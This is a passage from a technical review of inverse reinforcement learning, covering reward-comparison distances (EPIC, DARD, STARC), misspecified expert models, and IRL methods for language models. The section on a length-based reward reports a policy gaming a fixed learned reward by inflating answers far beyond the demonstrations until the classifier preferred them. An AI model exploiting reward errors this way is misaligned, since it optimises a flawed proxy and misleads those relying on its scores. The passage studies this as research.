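Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC on a version of the moved-wall maze that Fu and colleagues introduced for AIRL. They compared rewards learned from labels, from preferences between runs, and from demonstrations. They also designed a reward called Mirage for which EPIC would give a misleading distance. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

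The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward under two coverage distributions, one from random movement and one from a mix of random and expert movement. The scores are the true reward earned by new policies trained on each reward.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixed | Score, original maze | Score, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
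| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance distinguished good learned rewards from bad ones, including when the wall was moved. Random movement rarely reached the spot where the Mirage reward is too high, so Mirage's distance was small until Gleave and colleagues added the expert's movement to the random movement.

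The AIRL scores weaken the earlier evidence for reward transfer. Fu and colleagues reported that a state-only AIRL reward did almost as well as the true reward after the wall moved. In this re-test, the same kind of reward failed even in the original maze. The policy trained alongside it still imitated the expert well there, scoring −5.43, which again made the poor reward hard to detect.

### Taking the dynamics into account

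EPIC's first step averages over moves between unrelated states, which may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward far from its training data, where its values may be meaningless. It proposes DARD instead, which uses the environment's dynamics to choose more realistic moves.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and remove every difference that can't affect behaviour under given dynamics. Their family of distances includes the one that Skalse and Abate used to show how badly transfer can fail. One version works as follows:

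1. Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute its value V at each state under the reward.
2. Replace the reward for each state and action with the average of R + βV(s′) − V(s) over the next states s′.
3. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
4. Measure the distance between the two results.

At the junction, a random driver averages 1 per trip under both the true and the rival reward. On the old layout, step 2 gives +1 for action a and −1 for action b under both rewards, so the distance between them is 0. On the new layout, the true reward gives −1 for a and +1 for b while the rival still gives +1 and −1, so the distance is as large as possible. STARC can detect this from the new dynamics alone, whereas EPIC needed the right set of moves.

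Write J(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, the true loss from switching to π₂ satisfies

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound guarantees that when d is large, some switch that the learned reward approves of would be costly. EPIC has no such lower bound. Skalse and colleagues also argue that its upper bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity, because a reward can contain large numbers even when no policy earns much more than any other.

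On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. The estimates are much rougher with continuous states. In a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. Hao and colleagues didn't report either distance for the sepsis rewards, so it's hard to know how much of the 18.62 was harmless.

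### When the model of the expert is wrong

The errors discussed so far came from limited data or an ambiguous reward. IRL also needs a model of how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward, and real people don't fit the usual models exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a small mistake in this model can lead to a large mistake in the reward, depending on the kind of mistake.

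An expert's false beliefs can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose the driver doesn't know that the council has rebuilt the junction. The driver still takes action a on 88.1% of trips, expecting to reach X, but arrives at Y. An analyst who assumes that the driver knows the new layout, and that the reward depends only on the street, concludes that Y is worth 2 more than X. More recordings of the same mistake would make the analyst more confident in this conclusion. A learner that optimises this reward will avoid the street the driver wanted.

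The analyst can also be wrong about which actions were available. If a hospital had no free ventilators, an analyst who didn't know this might conclude from its records that the doctors were reluctant to ventilate. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

A wrong discount factor does less damage, as long as the timing of rewards stays the same. Suppose the driver has a discount factor of 0.9 and reaches X one step after leaving S, so the preference for a is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 infers that X is worth 3.6, because 0.5 × 3.6 is also 1.8. The errors in the discount factor and the reward cancel, even after the council swaps the streets. But if a diversion adds another step before X, the true preference falls to 1.62 and the analyst's estimate falls to 0.9. The driver would still take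 a on 83% of trips, while the analyst predicts 71%. Skalse and Abate add that people often don't discount at a constant rate, so no single factor would be right.

Misjudging the expert's noise often only rescales the inferred reward, as in Villin and colleagues' analysis, but the mistake can be more serious when the method uses an anchor, an action whose reward is fixed in advance. If the sepsis expert were half as noisy as the learner assumed, every inferred reward should be twice its true value, including the reward for "no treatment", but the learner holds that one fixed. To fit the data, the method adds potential shaping averaged over the old dynamics, which can lead to the wrong policy under new dynamics. The problem disappears if "no treatment" has the same reward in every state. Hao and colleagues assume that they know the expert's temperature and list a wrong value as an open risk.

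Mistakes that only rescale the reward or add potential shaping don't change which policies are best, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The driver's false belief is more serious because it changes the ranking of the streets.

According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) confirmed that wrong models of people can cause large errors in the reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation will always have some degenerate solutions available. For example, a driver who wants X and drives well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid X and reliably picks the wrong turn.

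## Language models and rewards learned from demonstration text

Language models are probably the most widely used cloned policies. A model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives the probability of each possible token. After training a model on large amounts of general text, developers usually give it prompts paired with good answers, which people or a stronger model wrote, and adjust it to make those answers more probable:

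$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the expert's answer. Developers call this step supervised fine-tuning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is behaviour cloning and has that method's weakness. In training, the model always continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own, which may already contain a mistake.

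### New prompts instead of new dynamics

Choosing a token adds it to the end of the text, so every action has one predictable outcome. Nothing like the rebuilding of the junction can happen, but the prompt or the model that writes the answers can change.

Fixed outcomes also leave less ambiguity about the reward. Language-model training usually replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. With a reward r(x, y) for the whole answer and a penalty of weight λ, the best policy is

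$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x). If the expert fits this model, the expert's policy determines the reward up to one constant per prompt, which can't change the ranking of two answers to the same prompt. In practice, though, there is often only one recorded answer per prompt and none at all for new prompts, so the reward depends heavily on how the network generalises.

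Switching to another model can cause an error similar to the one at the junction. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the expert writes the first 75% of the time. With λ = 1, the first answer's reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Someone then uses this reward to train a second model that initially prefers the second answer by four to one. The reward multiplies the odds of the first answer by 3, from 1:4 to 3:4, so the trained model gives that answer only 43% of the time. The reward reflects how the expert differed from the first model, but the second model needed a larger correction.

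### Ranking demonstrations above the model's own answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on ML-IRL, apply the same two-level problem to language models in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. To learn a reward, IRL must compare the demonstrations with something else, and here it uses the model's own answers. Each reward update raises the reward of the expert's answer to a prompt and lowers the reward of an answer the model wrote. The model then trains on the new reward.

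They illustrate the benefit with a prompt that has three possible answers, equally likely at first, and one demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning moves all the probability to the demonstrated answer. If the reward can't exceed 2λ, IRL gives that answer 79% and leaves about 11% for each of the others. The difference comes from the limit on the reward. Without it, maximizing the likelihood would keep raising the demonstrated answer's reward, and its probability under IRL would approach 100% too.

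Li and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy in their main test of an explicit reward. They used a separate 7-billion-parameter model to select the 10,000 best answers from a larger set as demonstrations. The policy trained with IRL scored higher than one fine-tuned on the same answers, but the scores came from the same model that had selected the demonstrations. They used the learned reward only to train the policy.

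Their second method uses the formula above to write the reward in terms of the policy, so it needs no separate reward network. Each update therefore raises the probability of the expert's answer and lowers that of the model's own answer. On a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that is a special case of this one, reached 61.02 with the same number of passes through the data.

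Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that the reward explains such gains. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, they prove that a simple version of SPIN makes the same average update as supervised fine-tuning. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_{y}\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

Lowering the probability of the model's own answers therefore has no effect on average, and only the supervised term remains. The same algebra applies to the gradient that Li and colleagues derive for their second method. In practice, though, they pass the difference between the two answers through a nonlinear function and reuse answers from older versions of the model. These changes make their updates differ from supervised fine-tuning and presumably produce the improvement.

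Wulfmeier and colleagues compared cloning with GAIL and IQ-Learn on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. They mostly ran IQ-Learn offline, on a fixed dataset. IQ-Learn matched or slightly beat cloning and produced more varied answers. With small training sets, cloning began to overfit on one summarisation task, while IQ-Learn did not. GAIL had to start from a cloned model and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

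Using IQ-Learn to train a language model on its own text made the answers more varied but barely improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a model can't delete a token, so it can't learn to undo a mistake as a robot can learn to regain its balance. With language models, IRL therefore loses much of the advantage over cloning that it gets on simulated robots from training on its own attempts.

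They also checked IQ-Learn's reward on answers that the trained model wrote to new prompts. Its rank correlation with a standard measure of summary quality was 0.64, compared with 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for correctness in mathematics. A reward computed the same way from the cloned model had correlations close to zero. They did not use the reward to choose between answers or to train another model.

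### When checking is easier than writing

Learning a reward first can't add information about what people want, because a reward model contains only information from its training data, and text that the policy writes afterwards adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the candidate rewards are exactly the log-probabilities of the candidate policies, learning a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. This agrees with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result on cloning and IRL.

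Training a separate reward model still helped in experiments by Swamy and colleagues, which used human preferences between pairs of summaries instead of demonstrations. One policy learned directly from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, had the policy write 25 summaries per prompt, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst. Both policies started from the same model and used the same training settings. The second policy had a higher win rate when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and a further round with the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of preference data.

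Their explanation is that checking a summary is easier than writing one. In a maze, a few successful paths are enough to learn that reaching the goal is good, but learning the policy directly requires knowing which way to turn in every square. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model learns a simple rule. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are good under some simple rule, while direct training has to search all policies. This is Ng and Russell's claim about succinct rewards, with the added assumption that training favours simple functions even when the reward model is as large as the policy.

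Several results support this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. When Swamy and colleagues limited summaries to two words, which makes writing about as easy as checking, the benefit shrank to about one percentage point. The benefit disappeared when the score was the word overlap with a particular person's summary, because a checker would need to know that summary and could copy it out. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that extra practice makes the search for a good policy easier, but nearly tripling the number of practice prompts barely helped.

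The last two tests changed more than the difficulty of checking. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind, and a reward model without access to the person's summary may be too inaccurate to help. Swamy and colleagues claim only that this explanation has the least evidence against it.

If they are right, IQ-Learn should gain little from its implicit reward. It learns a soft Q-function, which directly determines the policy and so should be about as hard to learn as the policy. Wulfmeier and colleagues found small gains in accuracy, which fits this prediction.

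### Learning to reason from finished answers

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When the demonstrations contain only final answers, learning a reward first has a further advantage over imitating the demonstrations directly. Direct imitation requires the probability of each answer, which is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it and is far too long to compute, whereas a reward can be computed from the answer alone.

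In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one language model as both policy and critic. The critic sees two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy, and earns a reward for identifying the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks the wrong one. A critic that judged single answers would end up guessing once the policy matched the expert, as GAIL's discriminator does, so they let the critic declare a tie, which earns the critic and the policy a partial reward each.

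They chose tasks that differ in how hard an answer is to check. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, which is much easier to check than to solve. Their method's accuracy there was 13.7 percentage points above that of other methods without an automatic checker, and close to that of reinforcement learning with one. On DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems where checking often means solving the problem again, its lead over such methods was still 8.2 points.

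Swamy and colleagues' explanation predicts little benefit when checking an answer is as hard as solving the problem. The DeepMath result seems to count against this, but the critic is given the expert's answer, and comparing two answers can be easy even when checking one from scratch is hard. The sizes of the two gains can't be fairly compared, because the DeepMath model was nearly five times as large. Both figures measure the policy's performance, so they don't show how well the critic would work with another model.

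Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested reuse directly in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, learns a reward for the reasoning itself from experts' written solutions by training a critic to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with errors deliberately added. Including both expert and model solutions in each group discourages the critic from simply recognising the expert's style.

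Policies trained on the reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. On school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 70.1% of questions correctly after supervised fine-tuning, 85.8% with a reward only at the end of the solution, and 38.4% with a reward on every token. The method also uses agreement with the expert's answer as a label, much like an answer key. Part of its lead may therefore come from checking answers, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do.

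The reward also helped after training. Fanconi and colleagues had each policy write 16 solutions to a new question and kept the one with the highest reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was for the weak Qwen2.5 policy, which rose from 38.4% to 55.7%, still below supervised fine-tuning.

They then used rewards trained with two other models to choose among solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5. All 18 combinations of reward and test dataset improved accuracy, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points, and in 12 of them the reward was trained on a different dataset. This is the most direct evidence here that a reward learned from text can work for new tasks and a new model. However, rewards trained on medical questions gave the same gains, to one decimal place, on the mathematics and science tests as rewards trained on those subjects, which could be a coincidence or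 a copying error. Choosing among existing answers is also a less demanding test of a reward than training a new policy to maximise it.

### A reward that rewards length

A policy trained on a reward can exploit the reward's errors. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) show this in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* with a reward simple enough to inspect. The reward depends on eight features of an answer: its length, scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, and the shares of five topics. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for adults and for children. A classifier learns which combinations of features distinguish these demonstrations from the policy's answers.

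For re-ranking, Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier on answers from a 20-billion-parameter model and had it choose the best of 16 answers to each new prompt. Excluding ties, its choice beat a random one in 58% of comparisons, although it could tell demonstrations from the model's answers far more reliably. They suggest that the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter.

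They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the reward after supervised fine-tuning. The scores below show how often another language model preferred the result to the original model, excluding ties. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 79.0%.

| Reward during training | Length included | Length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first fit | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refitted as the policy changed | 85.8% | 84.6% |

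The fixed reward failed because it had learned to score longer answers as more like the expert's. During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. For the adult audience, the length terms alone make the odds of being classified as the expert's about 11 times as high for an answer of 1,480 tokens as for one of 574. By the end, the classifier scored the policy's answer higher than the expert's in about 92% of pairs.

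Refitting kept the average near 648 tokens because the classifier learned to give lower scores to answers that had become too long. The final policy was good, but its final reward may not be safe to reuse. Sapora and colleagues found on simulated robots that a reward that keeps changing can guide one policy well and still fail when a new policy trains on it from scratch. Wiliński and colleagues repeated their procedure with a different model and a different dataset, but they learned a new reward each time, so those tests don't measure reward transfer.

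### When each inner solution is a training run

Developers can train a reward model once on human preferences, because every pair already contains a worse answer. Demonstrations don't include worse answers, so the policy has to supply them. These answers change as the policy improves, so the reward has to change too. None of these studies attempted a nested loop, which would train the language model to completion for every candidate reward.

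Generating text for practice takes much of the training time. On the largest model for which Wulfmeier and colleagues give timings, with 3 billion parameters, one cloning update took about 1.0 seconds and one IQ-Learn update about 1.4 seconds. Generating a batch of practice text added 1.8 seconds. IQ-Learn therefore took about a third longer than cloning when learning from a fixed dataset, and about three times as long when learning with practice.

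Li and colleagues reduce this computation by generating answers only occasionally and making many reward updates in between. With T rounds of generation and K reward updates per round, their bound on the squared gradient is of order 1/√(TK) + 1/T. More updates per round shrink the first term but not the second. In their experiments with a separate reward model, they used a single round, training first the reward on all the data and then the policy. The bound guarantees almost nothing at T = 1, but the policy still beat supervised fine-tuning.

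That schedule also trains the policy against a fixed reward, which failed for Wiliński and colleagues. One round is sometimes enough, but it lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. Cai and colleagues and Fanconi and colleagues both alternate small updates of the critic and the policy in a single loop. Fanconi and colleagues chose this because solving the two-level problem directly would take too much computation. They report that even the alternating version needs more computation than supervised fine-tuning, and that it can become unstable when every token gets a reward.
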